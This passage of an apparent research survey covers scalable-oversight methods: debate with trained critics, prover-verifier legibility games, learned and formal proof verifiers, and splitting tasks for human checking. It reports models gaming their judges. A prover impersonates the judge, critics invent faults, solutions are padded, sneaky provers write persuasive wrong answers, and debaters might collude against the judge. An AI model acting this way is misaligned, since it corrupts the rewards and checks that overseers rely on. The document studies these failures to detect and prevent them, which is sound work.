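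On programming problems, selecting against the judge alone made Alice win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a single critique reversed this. On grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting Alice reply to the critique helped on both kinds of task but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. Strengthening Bob made almost no difference to Alice's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

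Despite the average result, a stronger critique did help on five of the ten programming problems, because it contained a concrete input on which the program failed. On a sixth, Bob couldn't find such an input however many critiques he wrote, and choosing the most damaging one made things worse. The researchers consider the question open because their method can't detect small gains and their problems may have been too easy to need a better critic.

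Two training experiments favour training the critic over keeping it frozen. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. In *RLAC*, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds with a frozen critic, but stayed above 39% with a trained one. The run with the trained critic also produced slightly better programs, which solved 93.3% of one benchmark's problems, compared with 92.1% for the run with the frozen critic.

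These results are compatible. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on the next. In training, Alice can learn over thousands of problems which errors a frozen critic misses, much as she learned to impersonate the judge. Best-of-N selection is a sensible way to choose prompts or the number of turns before an expensive run, but its results are weak evidence that a frozen critic will keep the reward hard to exploit throughout the run.

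### Why an opponent helps

The original argument for debate is that a debater can point out flaws the judge would have missed. The first training experiment with a clear positive result gave this argument little support. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four points, while training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve it.

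Yet refutation contributed little. Over all of training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after double consultancy, in which neither side can answer the other. One-turn debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn ones. Debaters learned to quote nearly twice as much from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Much of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they had trained against. The researchers suggest that an opponent's presence in training makes such tactics less rewarding.

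An image experiment published in August 2026 separates the two explanations more clearly. The judge classified an image after seeing only four of its 36 squares. In consultancy, one player named a class and chose all four squares to support it. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four to try to lower the judge's confidence in that class. A program calculated the players' best moves without any training, and could weaken the players by making them pick at random from their better options.

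The judge had trained only on randomly chosen squares. As the consultant grew stronger, it found squares that misled this judge, and the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points across the six image sets. In debate, accuracy stayed roughly level, and with the players at full strength it was 5 to 23 points higher than in consultancy. But debate barely beat a much simpler method that used no players and averaged the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four squares. At its best, debate led this method by less than one point on four of the image sets and by no more than 2.9 points on the other two.

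The author concludes that the opponent acted mostly as a regularizer, which keeps an optimiser away from extreme solutions. The consultant exploited rare combinations of squares that the judge misread badly. Since an opponent chose half the squares, the first player could no longer reliably get those combinations.

Making a reward harder to exploit requires much weaker assumptions than debate's guarantees do. In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions that it could not settle from one side's evidence, provided both sides play optimally and the honest side can expose a lie. A critic used as a regularizer only has to make the judge's worst mistakes harder to reach, so it can still be useful if it plays badly and misses obfuscated arguments. But there is no reason to expect such a critic to help the judge do much better than it could with fair evidence.

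The author then trained judges on the evidence that each protocol produced, so that they learned how much weight to give it. Debate's advantage disappeared, because these judges had few weaknesses left for a player to exploit. On handwritten digits, when the judge could also see which digit the first player had named, the player's choice was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and at most 94.1% in debate. The judge had learned to accept the claim in most cases while penalising lies that it could detect.

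This result may not generalise far. Four random squares are often enough to identify a digit, but four random lines from a book rarely answer a question about its plot. The players also couldn't make arguments, which debaters use to do part of the judge's thinking.

The results on mathematics fit the regularizer explanation fairly well. Bob kept the judge's Matthews correlation with the correct answers steady for much longer but raised Alice's peak only slightly. But some of his critiques identified steps Alice had skipped, and the weakened judge benefited from another round of argument, so refutation may have played a part. Kenton and colleagues say they can't explain in detail why debate keeps the judge reliable.

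If Bob is mainly a regularizer, a developer should compare him with regularizers that need less compute. For example, debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to hack the judge, so the baseline should also be run at the lower rate. In a follow-up to the best-of-N study, one of the researchers at Arcadia Alignment found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique usually added little. Another option is for a judge that can solve the problem to write down its own answer before reading Alice's.

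Some simpler alternatives don't work. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, Alice learned to exploit this setup faster than in the baseline. Requiring Alice to write numbered steps lowered the model's peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Costs and warning signs

Debate training takes more steps to reach its peak because its learning rate is lower and only about half of each batch trains Alice to write solutions. The system must also generate critiques. If Alice and Bob share one model, learning one role may interfere with the other, but giving each its own model doubles the memory needed. These drawbacks make debate training hard to justify for a short run that ends before the baseline starts to decline, especially if the developer has enough correct answers to choose the best checkpoint.

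Anyone who uses a critic this way should keep a few hundred problems with known answers out of training and regularly test Alice, Bob and the judge on them. Some of the signs in the table can be detected only with those answers, though others are visible in the transcripts.

| Sign | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but accuracy on the known problems doesn't | Alice is exploiting the judge | Go back to an earlier checkpoint; add a critic or another round |
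| The judge rejects more correct answers, or Bob wins almost every time | Bob is exploiting the judge | Tighten the word limit; let Alice reply |
| Critiques quote text that isn't in the solution | Bob is inventing faults | Check quotations automatically and penalise false ones |
| Solutions contain remarks that pose as the judge's | Alice is impersonating the judge | Search for such remarks and penalise them |
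| The judge's assessments get much shorter | The judge has stopped checking | Use a stronger judge |
| Alice wins more often with the training judge but not with a different one | Her tactics suit one judge's weaknesses | Bring in a second judge |
| Answers make fewer claims | Alice is avoiding criticism by saying less | Track the number of correct claims as well as the error rate |

The last sign is easy to miss because the error rate can still look good. In *RLAC*, a model trained with a frozen critic wrote biographies with slightly fewer false statements per fact than a model whose critic was also trained. But its correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, while the other model's rose to 21.6.

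The developer should watch for two judging errors: accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting wrong answers is more damaging in a reward. But a critic that reduces those errors by attacking every answer will also lead the judge to reject correct ones, and eventually the model being trained will have nothing to learn from.

### Where the evidence stops

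Debate training works only if both players try to win. Kenton and colleagues note that already misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge. They start from models they believe are not misaligned enough to do this, and hope training keeps them that way. The mathematics experiment does not test that assumption.

The judge can limit the result even when the critic is capable. The critic, Bob, learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, and a better critic wouldn't solve either problem.

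The most important limitation is that these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Developers most need an AI judge for work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents, or code that has to be maintainable as well as pass its tests. On such tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, and Bob will have more room to nitpick. Kenton and colleagues plan to extend their work to these tasks, and suggest that researchers could train small models and use a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. That would show whether Alice is exploiting weaknesses peculiar to the small judge, but not whether she is exploiting weaknesses that both judges share. To detect those, a developer would still need experts to check a sample of her answers.

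## Training models to write solutions a weaker checker can follow

Experts can check more of a model's answers if the answers are easy to follow, but training for correctness alone can make them less so. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for reaching the right final answer to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways in one reply, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The decline was worst on problems the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

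The researchers call a solution legible if a reader can easily check it. They trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people also found those solutions easier to check.

### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

The prover writes solutions and the verifier scores each one. A prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that score well, or a sneaky role, in which it should write wrong ones that score well. A program counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches a known one, even if the solution reached that number through bad reasoning.

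Training runs in rounds:

1. Train the verifier, starting from its original weights, to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. In the first round, the untrained prover supplies the solutions. Later rounds mix in solutions from all earlier provers, in both roles.
2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning, also from its original weights. Each role comes up half the time.
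3. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

This order approximates the version of the game in which the verifier commits first. Every equilibrium of that version is complete and sound, but real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the procedure isn't guaranteed to reach one.

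The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average score of its attempts at the same problem. Suppose four attempts score 2, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, for an average of 0.5:

| Score | Relative to average | Final answer | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | right | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1 | right | −1 | −1 |
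| −0.5 | −1 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

A solution that scores below average loses a point even if it is right, so the prover can't ignore the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't fit the role, but it worked less well. The two roles quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. A tiny classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout that training, whereas with the reward in the table it was close to chance by the last round. Anyone who runs such a game can repeat this test with little compute.

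The size of the verifier matters too. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution answered a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect this happened because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

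### Accuracy, human checkers and the legibility tax

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. One early solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and then subtracted wrongly. A later one, about sharing the cost of paint, made only one error. It divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, which rounded up to four gallons instead of three and raised each person's share from $75 to $100.

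The helpful prover became more accurate, and people found its solutions easier to judge as training went on. In the main test, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the untrained model, which solved far fewer problems. Training therefore raised accuracy while keeping solutions about as legible as they were at the start.

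But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. The accuracy lost by training a model to write checkable solutions is called the legibility tax.

The evidence on wrong solutions is weaker. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, which suggests that errors that are hard for the small verifier to detect are also hard for people. But the ten contractors in this pilot saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. The pilot also tested solutions from a simpler scheme that had no roles and rewarded the prover only for its score. That scheme made verifiers harder to exploit but didn't significantly improve human accuracy, so developers can't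 assume that a more robust verifier means more legible solutions.

The result comes from grade-school problems, which no longer challenge leading models. It is still unknown whether the result carries over to problems that today's models find hard and whose solutions take a person hours to read. The method also needs known answers to train on.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated the legibility tax, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn the first model's working into a readable justification.

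Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's working so that a small verifier would accept it. The reward required the translator to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which was given the true answer, wrote persuasive solutions that ended in a wrong one. The verifier learned from both translators, in alternating rounds as before. Kim and Lee prove that, at equilibrium, the translator keeps the solver's answers and its solutions are checkable.

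On 1,024 test problems, the untrained model got 9.6% right, the solver 57.0% and the translator 56.9%. The paper's version of the older game reached 22.3%.

The translator matched the solver's accuracy largely because its prompt contained the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. This shows that an explanation written afterwards needn't reduce accuracy, but not that it's easier to check, which Kim and Lee didn't test with people. In their sample problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next. The trained translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the total as 168 without showing the addition. Kim and Lee describe this output as getting "straight to the point", but it omits the only step that separates it from the sneaky translator's answer of 126.

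The 22.3% is also a weak baseline. The prover in the older game had to write its finished proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could have been another main cause of the gap. They used small, old models (Llama-2-7b-chat to solve and translate, Qwen2-1.5B to verify), again on grade-school problems. The gap of nearly 35 points is therefore not a good estimate of the tax for a current model.

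A translator that must keep the solver's answer has to defend wrong answers too, and here 43% of the answers were wrong. This does no harm at equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but it can do harm before then. The training reward penalized persuasive rewrites of wrong answers, but it penalized unpersuasive ones more. In practice, it would be safer to let the translator flag answers it can't justify.

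### Verifiers that learn to grade proofs

Both games relied on a final answer that a program could check. A proof has no such answer, so developers train verifiers on experts' grades. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (November 2025) had mathematicians score proofs written by a model: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They rewarded a verifier for matching these scores, then used the verifier's scores to train a model to write proofs.

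Under this reward, a verifier given a flawed proof could earn full reward for the right score while inventing the flaws it reported. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. With its rating added to the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But because the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to exploit it.

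In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human graders. The verifier wrote many reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked the ones that alleged a flaw. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest reports, and full marks if it confirmed no alleged flaw. Shao and colleagues say that these scores agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. But if the verifier always missed a certain type of flaw, a proof with that flaw and no other confirmed flaw would get full marks, and the next verifier would learn to accept it.

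The best check was the final one, in which experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. They judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved, and gave the model 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Each proof of a fully solved problem had passed 64 verification attempts.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) compared verifiers' verdicts with expert labels on 888 university-level proofs written by models. General-purpose models often accepted flawed proofs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. Some correct verdicts rested on wrong reasons, and the models' average score fell by nine points when they also had to identify the errors properly.

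The researchers then trained a verifier of their own and measured the effect of each addition on 94 proofs kept out of training:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Rewarded for sound reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| More expert labels, mostly of flawed proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
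| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Accepts only if all eight attempts accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 |

The final verifier's combined score, the harmonic mean of the two columns, was 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. If the eight attempts had been independent and each had caught 77% of flawed proofs, together they would have missed almost none. The rate rose only to 85%, which suggests that the attempts mostly miss the same flaws. Kong and colleagues use this verifier to grade a benchmark, and using it as a training reward would be a harder test.

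Reading the proofs is the most direct way to check whether a prover has learned to exploit its verifier. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, and a second model graded each proof against a marking scheme. An experienced evaluator then checked a sample of the proofs against marks from a third model, Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. Gemini was sometimes slightly generous, and on one problem it gave a much higher mark than the evaluator, who had found an algebraic error and too many gaps. Grading the final proofs with a different model was a sensible precaution against tricks that work only on the training grader.

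Verifiers can also divide the work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system in which one agent flags possible errors and another classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. Like the meta-verifier, the system relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find.

### Proofs that a machine checks

In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, the prover writes its proof in a formal language, and a program rather than a learned verifier checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A more capable prover is no more likely to get a false theorem accepted, unless it finds a bug in the program or adds an axiom unnoticed. Soundness therefore doesn't depend on a scaling assumption, whereas with a learned verifier it does. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that even 99.99% accuracy would not be enough for mathematics, where results build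 on one another.

Lean can also supply a training reward. It reports which step of a failed proof went wrong, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this feedback to reward individual steps as well as whole proofs.

People must still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a developer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and reading the proof more closely wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the statement. People have to understand the statement and its definitions, but this may be much less work than following the proof.

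People may want to understand a proof even after Lean has checked it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues that mathematicians should also be able to understand a solution, and criticizes AI-written mathematics for often lacking an overview or any account of how the result relates to earlier work. A developer can train a model to explain a proof that Lean has already checked. The explanation might still mislead readers about why the theorem holds, but it can't get a false theorem accepted. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a similar approach to explaining formal certificates in English. In an optional version, a language model also scores the explanations for fluency, but this score has much less weight in training than consistency with the certificate.

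A machine-checked proof is the better choice when a task can be formalised with reasonable effort. But most of the work developers want to supervise, such as advice, summaries and research plans, has no formal statement to prove.

### Choosing a reader and testing with people

A developer should first consider who will check the output and how much time they will have. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that a short proof may be ideal for an expert but useless to a student. They made proofs shorter or simpler just by changing the prompt, though often with a moderate loss of correctness, so it makes sense to try prompting before training a model.

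If training is needed, a small model can stand in for the readers, but the developer should first check that its mistakes resemble theirs. One way to compare outputs is to give weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measure how often they can finish the problem, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Among 12 models, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first. So a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its reasoning will be to a weaker reader. Scores from off-the-shelf reward models didn't track the measure either. Because the researchers used only reasoning that led to correct answers, their results can't show whether wrong reasoning would be just as persuasive.

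Only a test with people can settle that. It should show participants equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from before and after training, in random order and with a realistic time limit. Some of the wrong solutions should come from the sneaky prover. Some participants should see only the answer, as in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), to show whether the explanation helps.

Studies should report results for right and wrong solutions separately, because people's overall accuracy can rise even if they get no better at telling the two apart. Suppose people accept 70% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones before the model is trained, and 90% and 50% afterwards. If 80% of the model's solutions are right both times, people's accuracy rises from 70% to 82%. But both acceptance rates rose by 20 points, so people have only become more trusting. Of every 100 solutions, they now accept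 ten wrong ones instead of six.

Separating solving from explaining makes most sense when the solver's working is long and exploratory, or when several audiences need different explanations of the same answer. It also avoids putting training pressure on the working, which Kirchner and colleagues warn could teach a model to hide its intentions. But the explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached its answer. That is a serious problem if the reader wants to know why an AI agent took some action, though it hardly matters for a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

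### When solutions persuade the verifier and mislead people

The most serious failure is that wrong solutions start to pass the verifier and convince human readers too, so people accept them more often with each round. If the verifier keeps getting better at judging solutions to problems with known answers while people don't, it may be relying on features that people can't see or use, and a different verifier might suit them better.

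*First Proof*, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, had at least two experts grade each of 39 solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the solutions often explained routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A checker with little time could easily spend it on the parts least likely to be wrong. It might help to ask the prover to mark the step it found hardest and to check that step first.

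A solution's length and polish can both mislead a checker. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics may exploit a reward model by adding many correct but unnecessary steps, or by writing very few steps. Petrov and colleagues found that when models fail to solve a problem, they often produce proofs that look elegant but are incorrect. Qu and colleagues' evaluator noted that one model's concise style made its mistakes harder to spot.

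The training run may give an earlier warning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on grade-school math soon learned to hack a small AI judge. When the hacking began, the size of the gradient, which determines how much each training step changes the model's weights, rose. A developer can monitor this without an answer key. But the paper cautions that a model could in principle settle into a wrong strategy where the gradient stays small, so developers still need the test with people even if they see no rise.

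## Splitting tasks into parts that people can check

A solution can be easy to follow at every step and still be too long for anyone to check. One remedy is to divide the checking, an idea that comes from amplification, the 2018 proposal to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. A developer who doesn't expect its guarantee to hold can drop the repeated retraining and keep the division of labour. For a report on whether a drug lowers blood pressure, the procedure might be:

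1. Split the question into parts that someone could answer without knowing the rest, such as what each clinical trial measured.
2. Have a fresh copy of the model answer each part and quote the passage it relied on.
3. Have people check some or all of the parts.
4. Combine the answers, and check the combination as a task in its own right.
5. Keep the whole tree of questions, answers and quotations.

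With that record, a reader who doubts a sentence in the report can trace it to a trial. This is useful even when splitting the task doesn't make the report more accurate.

### Early tests

Ought, a research non-profit, tested the idea under the name factored cognition, using people in place of models. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers tackled mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. In 48 hours of total work, the relays solved four of 40 puzzles. On one puzzle, a one-line bug remained at the end of a chain of 41 people.

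The result is weak evidence against splitting, because the players were inexperienced and 15 of the puzzles each had five players or fewer. But it does suggest that a good part is self-contained. One player sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading, and made the most progress when the notes described a job that could be done on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought (2020) then split up the task of checking an answer instead of the task of finding one. Experts read a film review, made a claim about it and backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Other experts added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

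Of the 49 claims, 24 were true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure accepted ten true claims and one false one, so it classified 69% correctly. However, Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%.

Ought later turned to research tools. It built software that chains calls to language models and lets the user inspect each call. It applied this software to questions about clinical trials.

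The largest early test with a model was *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), in which OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, so they never had to read the book. The researchers estimated that feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

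They tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, with raters who had read them. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than those at lower levels, which they attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal because it saw only that passage, and not the rest of the chapter, which makes clear that this is an invitation to dance.

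Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they can summarize it without splitting the task into parts. A rater who hasn't read the novel may still need the task split up to check the summary.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a task splits into three parts, each of those into three more, and so on. Suppose also that every part at the bottom of the tree (a leaf) has to be right, and that each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all the leaves are right is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of leaves. The last column of the table also includes the steps that combine the answers, assuming each of those is right 99% of the time too.

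| Levels | Leaves | All leaves right | All leaves and combining steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% | 96% |
| 2 | 9 | 91% | 88% |
| 3 | 27 | 76% | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 44% | 30% |

EleutherAI, a group that studies language models, saw a similar decline when GPT-3 worked out nested sums one operation at a time. It was right 66% of the time with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the sums still worked much better than asking for the answers directly, which GPT-3 got right 15%, 4% and 2% of the time.

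Redundancy helps greatly if errors are independent. If three copies attempt each leaf and the majority wins, a leaf goes wrong only about three times in 10,000, and the chance that all 81 leaves are right rises from 44% to 98%. But if half of the errors are on leaves that every copy gets wrong, the vote raises that chance to only 66%, and adding more copies can't raise it past 67%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting can go on a suitable task. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed each move until one proposal was *k* votes ahead. If each copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies agree with each other, the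 right move wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each move has a probability *p* = 0.99 of being correct and there is no voting, the first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average. Requiring a lead of four votes would give the whole run about a 99% chance of having no mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues used a more accurate model, required a lead of three, and completed the puzzle without an error.

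Even here, the errors weren't fully independent. The first two proposals were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these shared errors. The task was also unusually convenient because the prompt gave every copy the right strategy and a program could count votes by looking for identical answers. The experiment therefore shows that voting can remove mistakes in carrying out a known plan, but not that a model can find a good way to split a problem.

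### Feedback on each step

Developers can also train a model on judgments of its individual steps (process feedback) instead of only on its final answer (outcome feedback). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These step-error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed.

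The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on harder mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and process feedback clearly led to better final answers too. Using their best reward model, trained on 800,000 human labels of single steps, they solved 78% of a sample of test problems. They also got more out of the labels by choosing which solutions people reviewed. The earlier study used easier problems and fewer than 10,000 step labels, and either difference could explain why it found no advantage on final answers.

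Few teams can afford 800,000 labels, so recent work tries to get step-level judgments without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model label each step and then judge the whole solution, but rewards it only for the final verdict. This relies on the model needing sound step labels to reach a sound verdict. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed better with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels. But this kind of reward doesn't directly penalise wrong step labels, so people should check a sample of the labels before relying on them.

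Step-level rewards can also be hacked. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. This reward did worse than every other one tested, because the model learned to pad its solutions. In a ten-step solution with one wrong step, 90% of the steps are correct. If the model splits the nine correct steps into 99 trivial ones, the share rises to 99% even though the error remains.

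*VeriGate* (2026) combines step scores with a trusted check of the final answer, which is harder to exploit. Where a step has a formal specification, a program rather than a learned model can check it, as in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Learned step checkers may also fail on unfamiliar work. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), they usually did badly on problems harder than the standard sets, and worse than general models prompted to criticise each step.

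A developer who can check final answers may not need feedback on each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from outcome rewards alone. Step feedback is more useful on long tasks where checking the final result reveals little about what went wrong. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data analysis agents trained with step feedback scored 78.7% and 64.8% on two benchmarks. They outperformed agents trained on outcomes alone, whose reward stopped rising after 200 training steps.

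### Teams of agents

Many developers now split work among several AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving each the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could search news, company filings and other sources in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

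The planning logs show why. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the team used up its budget on messages.

Checking results before combining them helped to contain errors. On a measure of how far errors spread, estimated from the agents' logs, teams that joined their results without checking scored 17.2 and teams with a coordinator scored 4.4. The effect on finished work was much smaller, since teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

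A coordinator can stop only the errors it detects. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this with a detection rate, the chance that the coordinator notices a given error. With 81 leaves that are each right 99% of the time, a coordinator that caught and fixed half the errors would raise the chance that the whole is correct from 44% to 67%. The coordinator is likely to notice when two parts give different dates for the same event, but it will probably miss a wrong figure that contradicts nothing else.

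### Problems that may not split

Some tasks split well, but alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a deliberately one-sided post that many important ones don't. He said that companies split intellectual work badly even when their staff mean well, and that models that imitate people would do no better. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract together, the result is usually worse than what an owner with legal expertise would write, because neither the owner nor the lawyer knows everything that matters. In a large tree of subtasks, persuasive answers would also tend to survive each round of combining, whether or not they were true.

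Another researcher gave an example from hardware engineering. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is a different algorithm, and only someone who understands both lasers and algorithms will think of it. Ten engineers who keep explaining things to each other can build a better device than any one of them, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each could not.

Critics of the post replied that copies of one model would have no careers or departments to protect. A developer could also work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. The relay was also a harsh test, and one researcher had predicted that ten-minute turns would fail on the harder puzzles but thought a 45-minute puzzle might be feasible. Wentworth answered the critics that even start-ups of about 20 people with a shared goal had plenty of trouble coordinating.

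The results on agent teams support Wentworth's objection, since the agents had no careers to protect and still hindered each other on planning tasks. But the same teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis. The objection is strongest against a plan to align AI by splitting every problem, because that plan would fail if even one essential subproblem couldn't be split. It matters much less to people who want to check one kind of report and can test whether that kind can be split.

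### How deep to split and what to check

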